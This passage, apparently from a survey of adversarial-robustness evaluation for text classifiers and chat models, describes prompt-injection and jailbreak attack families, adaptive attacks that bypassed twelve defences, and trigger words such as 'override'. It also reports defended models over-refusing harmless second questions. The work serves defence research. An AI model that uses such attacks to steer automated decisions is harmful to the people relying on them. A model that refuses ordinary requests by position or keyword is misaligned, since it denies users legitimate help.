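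The mean over attacks is the most common summary, but it can rank defences differently from other reasonable measures. Suppose two defended classifiers each label 100 unaltered texts correctly and are then tested with three attacks on those texts. The table shows how many texts each model still labels correctly.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst attack | Texts that survive all three |
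|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Defence B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |

Defence A has the better average, but Defence B does better against its worst attack. The share of texts that survive every attack is higher with Defence A. Attacks 1 and 2 break only texts that Attack 3 also breaks under Defence A, so 40 texts survive all three. Under Defence B, the three attacks break mostly different texts, and only 10 survive them all.

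The right measure depends on how the attacker chooses a method. The average over the three attacks suits an attacker who picks one at random. The worst case suits an attacker who must use one method for every text and knows which is best. If the attacker can try every method on each text, only the texts that survive all of them are safe. The "any attack" rates for MixAT and distributional adversarial training measured the remaining share, where at least one attack succeeded.

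As in the comparison of CAT with distributional adversarial training, separate figures give only a range for this share. If the accuracies under *m* attacks are *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the share *s* that survives all of them satisfies

$$\max\Big(0,\;\sum_i a_i-(m-1)\Big)\le s\le\min_i a_i .$$

For Defence A, *s* could be from 10% to 40%, and for Defence B from 0% to 60%. To calculate *s*, researchers need to keep the result for each text under each attack.

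The average also depends on how many similar attacks are in the test. Adding a near-copy of Attack 1 would raise Defence A's average from 70 to 75 without making the model any safer.

The ranking of real defences can reverse when they are compared by their worst result instead of their average. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested several defences on Mistral-7B against 13 attacks. For each attack, they scored a defence by the share of the attack's successes that it prevented. Hidden State Guard, a filter that checks hidden representations and blocks suspicious prompts, prevented 88% on average, compared with 71% for circuit breakers. But its lowest score was 20.3%, against translated requests, while the lowest score for circuit breakers was 23.0%, against an attack that splits a request into parts.

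These percentages are relative, so the attack with the lowest score may not be the most dangerous. Combined with the success rates for undefended Mistral, they imply that the most successful attack still worked about 52% of the time against Hidden State Guard and 43% against circuit breakers. On average, attacks worked about 7% of the time against Hidden State Guard and 17% against circuit breakers.

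### How many tries does the attacker get?

A success rate means little without the number of queries allowed, because repeated tries raise the chance of success. Maple and colleagues allow one prompt per attempt. At the other extreme, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that a standard GCG search takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short string.

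Xu and colleagues counted the tokens processed in their attacks on Llama-3-8B, which ranged from about 900 to 444,000 per request. Attacks that used more tokens didn't reliably succeed more often. PAIR used about 74,000 tokens and succeeded 37% of the time, while ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and hides them inside other tasks, used about 5,700 and succeeded 66% of the time. Giving every attack the same token limit would make them easier to compare, and measuring success rates at several limits would show whether a defence merely delays an attacker.

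Repeated runs matter even with a fixed budget. When Xu and colleagues generated ten ReNeLLM prompts for each of 12 questions, the outcome varied across the ten prompts for every question.

Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluators should give attackers a large computing budget, because the purpose is to learn whether the defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They distinguish a defence that would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver from one that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day. The resources an attack needs still matter to a developer who can limit queries, but a claim based on those resources should state how much an attack requires.

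### When does a changed answer count as a failure?

Suppose an attack alters 100 film reviews and breaks the rules by changing the meaning of ten. A perfect classifier would give those ten new labels, but its measured accuracy under attack would be 90% if the test kept the old ones. A model that ignored the altered words could score 100%. Invalid attacks can therefore make a model that is less sensitive to meaning appear more robust.

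Salman and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting what their visible attacks could change. The attacks could alter only words from a list of 500 common spam keywords, normally by one character each, and had to leave web links, email addresses and phone numbers intact. Such rules take less work than having people relabel every text, but they don't guarantee that the meaning stays the same, especially when an attack replaces a word.

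The researchers also sent altered messages between real phones. Look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact, but the control characters used to reorder text did not, so they excluded reordering from their realistic threats. The 4.0-point gap was therefore measured on an attack that couldn't reach a user by SMS in this form.

#### Refusals that look like robustness

Most jailbreak tests count a refusal as a success for the defence, even if the model is only reacting to the look of the prompt.

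Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. They calculated a "resilience gap", the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share under attack. On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero.

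Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may be robust, or they may have misunderstood the altered prompts or refused because of the jailbreak's wording. The automated judge may also have made errors. Putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates would help separate these explanations, because a model that refused those too would be reacting to the template.

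Xu and colleagues warn that a defence can also seem robust by always producing safe-looking but useless text, so a robustness score needs to be reported with a measure of usefulness.

### The limits of standard toolkits

Tests of text classifiers often rely on a few ready-made attacks. To test PURE, Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS with their default settings in TextAttack, a free software library. They explain that the library has limited support for newer methods, with coverage up to 2021, and cite 13 studies from 2022 to 2024 as evidence that researchers widely accept these three attacks.

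Shared tools make results easier to reproduce and compare, but these three attacks don't cover inserted sentences or full rewrites. Adding other attacks can take extra programming. For example, Salman and colleagues had to extend TextAttack to insert spaces within words.

An attack also becomes less unseen the longer researchers use it to test defences. If teams mostly publish the methods that do best against TextFooler, published defences may look more robust to it than to an equally strong attack that nobody has used to select methods.

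Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret, partly so that developers can't train models to pass the test. Authorised reviewers can inspect the prompts, but other researchers can't check how closely they resemble a model's training data. The benchmark also uses known attack techniques, so developers may already have seen the same families of attack, even if they haven't seen the prompts.

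### Why do static tests overstate robustness?

A static test uses a fixed set of adversarial inputs, often ones that worked against earlier models. If *S* is that set and *B* contains every input the attacker is allowed to use, then

$$\max_{x'\in S}L(x')\le\max_{x'\in B}L(x').$$

The worst result in the static test can't be more severe than the worst an attacker could achieve, and it may be much less severe. A defence can also disrupt the prompts in *S* but leave similar ones effective. The SMS study has this limitation because its researchers generated the altered messages in advance and gave the same ones to every detector.

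Rerunning an existing attack against each defended model is a harder test, but the attack may still miss an obvious way to get past a defence it wasn't designed to beat.

Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although almost no successful attacks had originally been reported for most of them.

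An adaptive attack can be a familiar attack adjusted to exploit the defence, so it doesn't have to belong to an unseen family. A defence can pass a test on held-out families and fail one with adaptive attacks, or the reverse, because the first measures whether protection extends to a different kind of input and the second measures whether it lasts once someone tries to defeat it.

Adaptive tests are also poorly suited to ranking defences. Nasr and colleagues chose attacks to suit each defence and largely kept the benchmarks from the original papers, so they caution against comparing the resulting attack success rates. A successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed one may only mean that the attackers lacked skill or stopped too soon. Human testers often find jailbreaks that automated searches miss, but they are expensive and vary in skill.

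## How are general gains separated from attack-specific gains?

A defended model may resist attacks that were not used in its training because of the defence, or simply because it had more training than the model it is compared with. Comparing it with a matched control separates these explanations. The control is trained in the same way and on as much data, but without the component that distinguishes the defence.

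The general gain is how much attack success falls, relative to this control, on unseen attack families. The fall on seen families also includes whatever the model learned about those particular attacks, so the attack-specific gain is the fall on seen families minus the general gain.

### Calculating the two gains

If an attack family succeeds at rate *c* against the control and rate *d* against the defended model, the relative fall is

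$$\text{fall}=\frac{c-d}{c}.$$

Suppose seen attacks succeed 40% of the time against the control and 10% against the defended model, while unseen attacks succeed 50% and 35% of the time. The relative reduction in success rate is 75% for seen attacks and 30% for unseen attacks. The general gain is therefore 30%, and the remaining 45 percentage points of the reduction for seen attacks are attack-specific.

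Suppose that unseen attacks succeeded 60% of the time against the model before any extra training. A researcher without a control would calculate a general gain of 42%, although part of that gain would come from ordinary training.

Differences in percentage points can mislead because attack families start from different success rates. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time against the control, its success rate can't fall by 20 points. Relative reductions can exaggerate small changes, since a fall from 2% to 1% counts as a 50% reduction but may amount to one or two texts. It helps to report both measures.

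The subtraction also assumes that unseen attacks are no harder to defend against than seen ones. Researchers can check this by swapping which attack families are seen and which are unseen, as in leave-one-family-out testing.

### Antares-Smaug: four families in training, nine held out

In November 2026, Khan and Akhil P built an experiment around this kind of comparison (*Antares-Smaug*). They attacked Laya, an open-weight model with 421 million parameters. Laya takes a text, a question and a list of named options, and gives each option a probability. Software may act on the answer without a person seeing it, so someone who writes part of the text, such as a customer filing a support ticket, could try to steer the choice.

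The defences could draw on four "build" families: sentences that order the model to pick an option, text that leaks a false label, character noise, and irrelevant boilerplate. Nine families were off limits:

- newly worded orders
- imitation chat markup
- false claims that somebody has confirmed the answer
- edited option descriptions
- decoy options
- Unicode tricks, such as invisible characters
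- disguised orders
- long passages that name an option
- new boilerplate

For most attack families, an attack succeeds if the model chooses the attacker's option. For character edits and boilerplate, any wrong answer counts as a success. Both rates cover only items that the model answers correctly before the attack, as is usual for classifiers.

The control and the defended models all started from the released Laya and trained on the same 2,818 rows plus the same 761 copied rows. The copied rows were left unchanged for the control but had attacks from the build families added for the defended models.

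The table compares the control with the model trained on all four build families. Some rates are approximate because the set of items differs slightly between comparisons.

| Attacks | Role | Control | Defended | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and leaked labels | Seen | 20.0% | 0.4% | 98% |
| Character noise and boilerplate | Seen | 16.6% | 10.4% | 37% |
| New orders, chat markup and false claims | Unseen | 33.4% | 3.4% | 90% |
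| Disguised orders and passages naming an option | Unseen | 15.1% | 6.6% | 56% |
| Edited descriptions and decoys | Unseen | 5.0% | 2.9% | 42% |
| New boilerplate | Unseen | 17.0% | 9.6% | 44% |
| Unicode tricks | Unseen | 34.7% | 31.7% | 9% |

For injected sentences, almost all of the gain is general, with a fall of 90% on unseen wordings compared with 98% on seen ones. For Unicode tricks there is hardly any gain, with a fall of only 3 points. The paper's summary gives a larger fall for character edits, from 25% to 20%, because it averages the Unicode tricks with the new boilerplate, where the defence helped much more. The defence therefore generalises within one kind of attack but not to a different kind.

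The held-out sentences succeeded about 61% of the time against the released Laya, about 34% against the control and 4% against the defended model. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounts for nearly half of the 57-point fall between the released and defended models. However, the ordinary rows included 109 in which a sentence tries to steer the label, so injected sentences were not completely new to either fine-tuned model.

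#### Why did sentences transfer and characters not?

Khan and Akhil P also trained models on one family at a time. Training only on orders cut the success of the held-out sentences by 30 points, as much as training on all four families did. This contradicted their written prediction that training on one family would help against that family and little else.

These attacks all name an answer option. Against the released model, an order that named no option worked about 5% of the time, while telling the model that the answer was definitely *not* a given option made it choose that option 32% of the time. The new wordings therefore largely recombine elements of the training attacks, as *Adversarial Déjà Vu* found for jailbreaks.

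Character edits work differently. The damage they did closely tracked the number of extra tokens they produced (rank correlation 0.96), which suggests that they break familiar words into pieces the model handles badly. Training on character noise lowered the success of character-noise attacks by only 5.8 points, and of Unicode tricks by 3.7. The weak result on Unicode tricks is therefore only partly a failure to generalise, because the training helped little even against the attacks it covered. It also made new boilerplate 6.2 points more damaging.

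#### What if the attacker picks the best string?

The rates above are averages over fixed strings. Khan and Akhil P also let the attacker use the best of 34 held-out strings for each item. Against the model trained on all four build families, the attack succeeded an average of 5% of the time with a single string, 26% with the best of ten, and 58% with the best of all 34.

If each string had an independent 5.3% chance of succeeding on each item, 34 tries would succeed on about 84% of items. The lower measured rate means successes cluster on the same vulnerable items. Even so, a defence that stops 95% of single attempts leaves more than half of the items open to an attacker who has a short list of strings and can see which one works.

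The defence also looks less effective when compared with a model fine-tuned only on the ordinary rows. It cuts the average success rate by 77%, from 23.2% to 5.3%, but the best-of-34 rate by only 33%, from 87.0% to 57.9%. This model is not the matched control, which the best-of-34 test did not include.

#### A frozen sanitiser

A sanitiser rewrites the text before the model processes it, so the matched control is the same model without the sanitiser. Khan and Akhil P wrote one using only the build families. It removed certain invisible characters, replaced look-alike letters and dropped sentences that matched a list of suspicious phrases. They recorded a digital fingerprint of its code before any held-out results existed, which made later changes detectable.

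On the model fine-tuned on ordinary rows, this frozen sanitiser cut the success rate of orders and leaked labels by 72%, from 22.9% to 6.5%. It cut the success rate of the held-out sentences by only 27%, from 36.8% to 27.0%. Of the 72% reduction, 27 points are therefore general and 45 are attack-specific, the reverse of the result for fine-tuning. An attacker with all 34 strings still succeeded on 84% of items, compared with 87% without the sanitiser.

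Another sanitiser was written with the full list of attack families in mind. It reduced the success rate of held-out sentences to 15.5% and that of Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%, while the frozen sanitiser only reduced Unicode tricks to 23.7%. The paper doesn't present these as held-out results. The difference between the two sanitisers shows how much a designer's knowledge of the attacks can help, even when the training data contains none of them.

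#### A check that uses no labels

The third defence withholds suspicious answers. It deletes the option names from the text and measures how much the model's probabilities change. For held-out attacks that name an option or add one, this check separated successful attacks from the unattacked versions of the same items with an AUC of 0.95. For Unicode tricks and boilerplate, the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

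The check needs no examples of attacks, but it assumes that an attack works through an option's name. Its threshold also generalised less well than its AUC. When set to flag 5% of clean texts on familiar tasks, the check flagged 8% on a new set of options and in other languages, where it caught about two thirds of the successful attacks.

#### How far do the results reach?

These results come from one underlying model and 566 synthetic items, whose texts and labels came from language models. Each adversarially fine-tuned model was trained only once. Two runs of the ordinary recipe differed by 1.1 points on average. The fall for sentences is too large to attribute to this variation, but a difference of a point or two between defences could be.

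Khan and Akhil P wrote both the build and the held-out families, most of which have five or fewer strings. Held-out attacks written by someone else could give different rates. They didn't run the consistency check on the adversarially trained models or test any attack that uses gradients to search for new strings.

### Do other models show the same divide?

Models that score texts show a similar divide between edits and insertions. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* covers retrievers and rerankers, which order search results, and reward models, which grade a chat model's answers during training. An editing attack alters an irrelevant passage or a bad answer until it outscores a good one. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence to a good text and succeeds if the score rises.

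The researchers gave the editing attacks a very large budget, so most of them eventually succeeded. Training on simple character and word edits lowered their success rate against retrievers only from 99.7% to 94.8%, but it raised the average number of steps they needed from 63 to 161. When success rates are close to 100%, the number of steps is a better measure of the gain. The table shows the average number of steps for the editing attacks, counting a failed search as 512, and the success rate for sentence injection. HotFlip is the gradient-based token-swapping attack.

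| Model | Adversarial training | Steps, simple edits | Steps, HotFlip | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | None | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Reranker | Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| Reranker | Embedding perturbations | 168 | 76 | 20.1% |
| Reranker | Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| Reward model | None | 98 | 94 | 2.3% |
| Reward model | Simple edits | 256 | 176 | 1.8% |
| Reward model | Embedding perturbations | 148 | 123 | 2.0% |
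| Reward model | Inserted text | 163 | 142 | 0.03% |

Training rerankers on edits protected them against other edits but not against inserted sentences, and training them on inserted text didn't protect them against edits. Training reward models on inserted text, however, also made them harder to fool with edits, and it helped more than perturbing the embeddings did. The paper doesn't establish why.

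The rows for embedding perturbations are the most relevant to attack-agnostic defence. This training uses no text attack, so all the test attacks are unseen and all of the improvement is general. After it, attacks using simple edits needed 38% more steps against the reranker and 51% more against the reward model. The reranker improved by only 4% against fluent word swaps, and the success rate of sentence injection fell by only one point.

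The undefended models are close to matched controls because they trained on the same data with the same main loss. But the defended models also processed an altered copy of each text, so the amount of training differs. The researchers chose the medium training strength used here based on the loss on unaltered text, so the test attacks did not influence the tuning.

#### Model size can change the gain

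Howe and colleagues found that protection often transferred better in larger models, but smaller models benefited more from training on random strings when the attack was GCG. A control model therefore needs to be the same size as the defended model, and a gain measured at one size may not hold at another.

The three attacks all append a string to the text, so transfer between them shows that a defence resists a new search method, but not that it resists a new attack family.

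The gain also depends on how much compute the attacker uses. In the settings Howe and colleagues studied, the attack success rate rose when the attacker and the defender both doubled their compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that defenders might gain the advantage if this trend continues. Until then, a gain measured with a short attack could disappear against a longer one.

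### What a missing control conceals

*destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that classify the sentiment of Bangla text. Each model was trained on paraphrased attacks, back-translated attacks (translated into English and back), or all the attack families combined. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded, averaged over the five models and four datasets.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all |
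|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on all the attacks gave the lowest rate in every row. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that training on one attack also protects against others, but every model in the table had adversarial training. They say the matched test of undefended models is still under way. Without its results, neither the general nor the attack-specific gain can be calculated, so BAE's 56.2% could be a large improvement, no change or a deterioration.

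The paper includes an earlier test of one undefended BanglaBERT model, on which paraphrases succeeded about 13% of the time. The average for the adversarially trained BanglaBERT models is 16.3%. The earlier test used a different model, texts and procedure, so this comparison doesn't show that training made the models more vulnerable, but it is hard to tell from the later figures alone whether training helped.

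The differences between columns also provide little evidence of attack-specific learning. Models trained on paraphrases resisted paraphrases slightly less well than models trained on back-translations did. Each setting had only one training run, so gaps of one or two points could easily be chance.

### Surface cues can pass for general robustness

A defence can do well on held-out attacks without recognising what makes them attacks. For example, if the seen and unseen attacks both tend to come at the end of the text, a model can resist both by ignoring the end of every text. An ordinary held-out test would count this as a general gain. The shortcut shows up only on harmless inputs that have relevant content at the end.

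In January 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues ran such tests on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes (*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*). Two of these defences, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune a chat model to ignore such instructions. The researchers put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and measured how often each model refused. The table shows refusal rates on questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

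| Model | Defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models evidently treat a later request as suspicious because of its position. This may be partly intended, since StruQ separates the developer's instructions from the data and trains the model to prioritise the instructions. Ignoring a second question would therefore be correct if it were in the data, but it is a failure when the same user asks both questions in an ordinary prompt.

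The results in *Antares-Smaug* hint at the same shortcut. Training Laya on irrelevant boilerplate, which contains no orders, lowered the success of held-out sentence attacks by 15.8 points, nearly half of the control's rate. Part of the general gain on sentences may therefore come from learning to discount any added text. Accuracy on clean items hardly changed, but a better test would use genuine tickets whose last sentence names an option and matters to the answer.

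#### Do trigger words cause refusals?

Li and colleagues also tested 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "override". They report that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 percentage points across fine-tuned models and separate filters, but their results show increases that large for only two of the five filters. ProtectAIv2 rejected 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts and 53.9% of those with trigger words, and LakeraGuard rejected 9.1% and 58.5%. The fine-tuned models' refusal rates on the trigger-word prompts ranged from 3 points lower to 12 points higher than those of their undefended versions.

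Comparing ordinary prompts with trigger prompts also mixes the effect of the trigger words with the effect of the different requests in each set. Deleting the trigger words from the trigger prompts is a cleaner test. This lowered ProtectAIv2's rejection rate by 30 percentage points but LakeraGuard's by only 11, to 47.7%, so most of LakeraGuard's false alarms on this set must have a cause other than the trigger words.

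The paper describes a third shortcut, in which defended models do worse on unfamiliar topics. Most of the supporting accuracy figures match averages over first and second questions, so they largely reflect the position effect. On first questions alone, StruQ lowered Llama-3's MMLU accuracy from 68% to 60%, and SecAlign lowered it to 55%.

### Could the model have trained on the benchmark?

A new model may score well on a public set of harmful requests because its developer trained it on them. Even if the attack methods are new to the model, the score would then make its defence look more general than it is.

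Xu and colleagues tested whether newer models do better on HarmBench, released in early 2024, because they have memorised its requests. They wrote new harmful requests that overlapped little with HarmBench's and ran the same 13 attacks. Models released after HarmBench still resisted better than older ones, but the advantage they report shrank from 40.2 to 36.0 points. Memorisation therefore explains at most a small part of the original advantage.

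Xu and colleagues also simulated exposure to HarmBench by fine-tuning two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on it. The average attack success rate fell by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on the new requests. Attacks on the fine-tuned models still succeeded 32.1% of the time on HarmBench, compared with 19.8% for the newer o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers conclude that the newer models' robustness comes mainly from better training methods rather than exposure to the benchmark.

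The near-equal falls may be due to a copying error. The published results for the fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench and the fine-tuned Qwen on the new requests are identical for all 13 attacks. The unaffected columns imply a fall of 20 points for Qwen on HarmBench and 18 points for Mistral on the new requests. These falls are still similar, but they come from different models, so they can't show how well either model's gain carried over to the new requests.

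A matched control is missing here too. Fine-tuning on HarmBench trains a model to refuse harmful requests in general and also exposes it to the benchmark's particular requests. Fine-tuning another copy of each model on the same number of harmful requests from other sources would separate these effects. If that copy did as well on HarmBench as the one trained on it, familiarity with the benchmark would have contributed nothing.

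The comparison with newer models is even less controlled, because they differ from the two older ones in size, pre-training and safety training. DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B are also newer than HarmBench but had average attack success rates of about 62%, so a later release date did not guarantee robustness.

### A bound on the loss under unseen attacks

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives a condition under which robustness must extend to attacks not used in training. Let *S*(*x*) contain the altered versions of an input *x* that the defender trains against, and let *T*(*x*) contain every version that the real attacker may use, including all those in *S*(*x*). *L*_S and *L*_T are the average worst-case losses over these sets.

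The model consists of a part *h* that computes a representation and a classifier that reads the label from it. The variation of *h* is the greatest distance between the representations of two permitted versions of the same input, averaged over inputs:

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert .$$

The theorem then limits the additional loss from unseen attacks:

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

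Here σ limits how steeply the classifier's output can change with the representation, and ρ limits how steeply the loss can change with that output. The worst version in *S*(*x*) and the worst in *T*(*x*) both belong to *T*(*x*), so their representations are on average no further apart than the variation. Their losses therefore differ on average by at most ρσ times the variation. If ρ is 1, σ is 2 and the variation is 0.3, unseen attacks add at most 0.6 to the average loss.

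This formalises the hope behind many attack-agnostic defences, that a stable representation protects against attacks not listed in advance. For a chat model, the representation would also have to stay stable when a prompt is translated or framed as fiction.

#### What does the bound require in practice?

The defender can't calculate *V*(*h*,*T*) without knowing the unseen attacks. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, which gives an upper limit on the variation under *T* based on the variation under *S*. Suppose synonym swaps never move a representation more than three times as far as typos do. Training that reduces the variation under typos from 0.10 to 0.05 then lowers the limit for synonyms from 0.30 to 0.15. Their method, variation regularisation, adds the variation under *S* to the adversarial training loss.

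It improved robustness to unseen attacks on several image datasets, by 21% over the previous best method for one group of attacks. Text is harder because the theorem doesn't supply the expansion function. In the Laya results, training made injected sentences almost harmless but left Unicode tricks nearly as effective as before, which suggests the assumption could fail badly. If the attack success rates reflect how far the representations move, a function linking the two kinds of attack would have to be so steep that the bound would be almost useless.

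As with PURE, a smaller movement doesn't by itself make the label harder to change. Dividing every representation by ten cuts the variation by 90%, but if the classifier's weights grow tenfold to compensate, σ rises tenfold and the bound stays the same. Measurements of movement therefore need to account for the classifier's steepness.

### A checklist for an experiment

1. List every attack family that informed the design, training, tuning or final choice of the defence, and count all of them as seen. Fix the defence before running any held-out attack.
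2. Hold out families that change the input in different ways. Include at least one character-level attack, one word-level attack, one inserted sentence and one full rewrite.
3. Train the control from the same starting model, with the same number of examples, steps and tuning attempts. Where the defended model trains on altered texts, give the control unaltered copies. If the defence has two ingredients, use the four-model design.
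4. Repeat the training of both models with several random seeds, and test them on the same texts. With separate samples of 500 texts each, a fall from 35% to 32% would have a standard error of about 3 points. Paired results usually give a more precise estimate.
5. Run each attack afresh against each model with the same budget, on texts that both models get right beforehand. If nearly every attack succeeds, record how many steps it needed.
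6. Report the control's rate, the defended model's rate and the relative fall separately for each family.
7. Let the attacker keep the best of several strings for each text, and show how the success rate grows with the number of tries. Then run an adaptive attack against the finished defence.
8. Test harmless inputs that share the attacks' position, vocabulary and format, and compare refusals and accuracy with the control's.
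9. For chat models, add harmful requests written after the model's training data were collected. To estimate the effect of exposure to a benchmark, fine-tune one copy of the model on the benchmark and another on equally many requests from elsewhere.
10. If the defence is supposed to stabilise hidden representations, measure how far the held-out attacks move them in both models. A fall in attack success without a fall in movement would mean that the defence works for some other reason.
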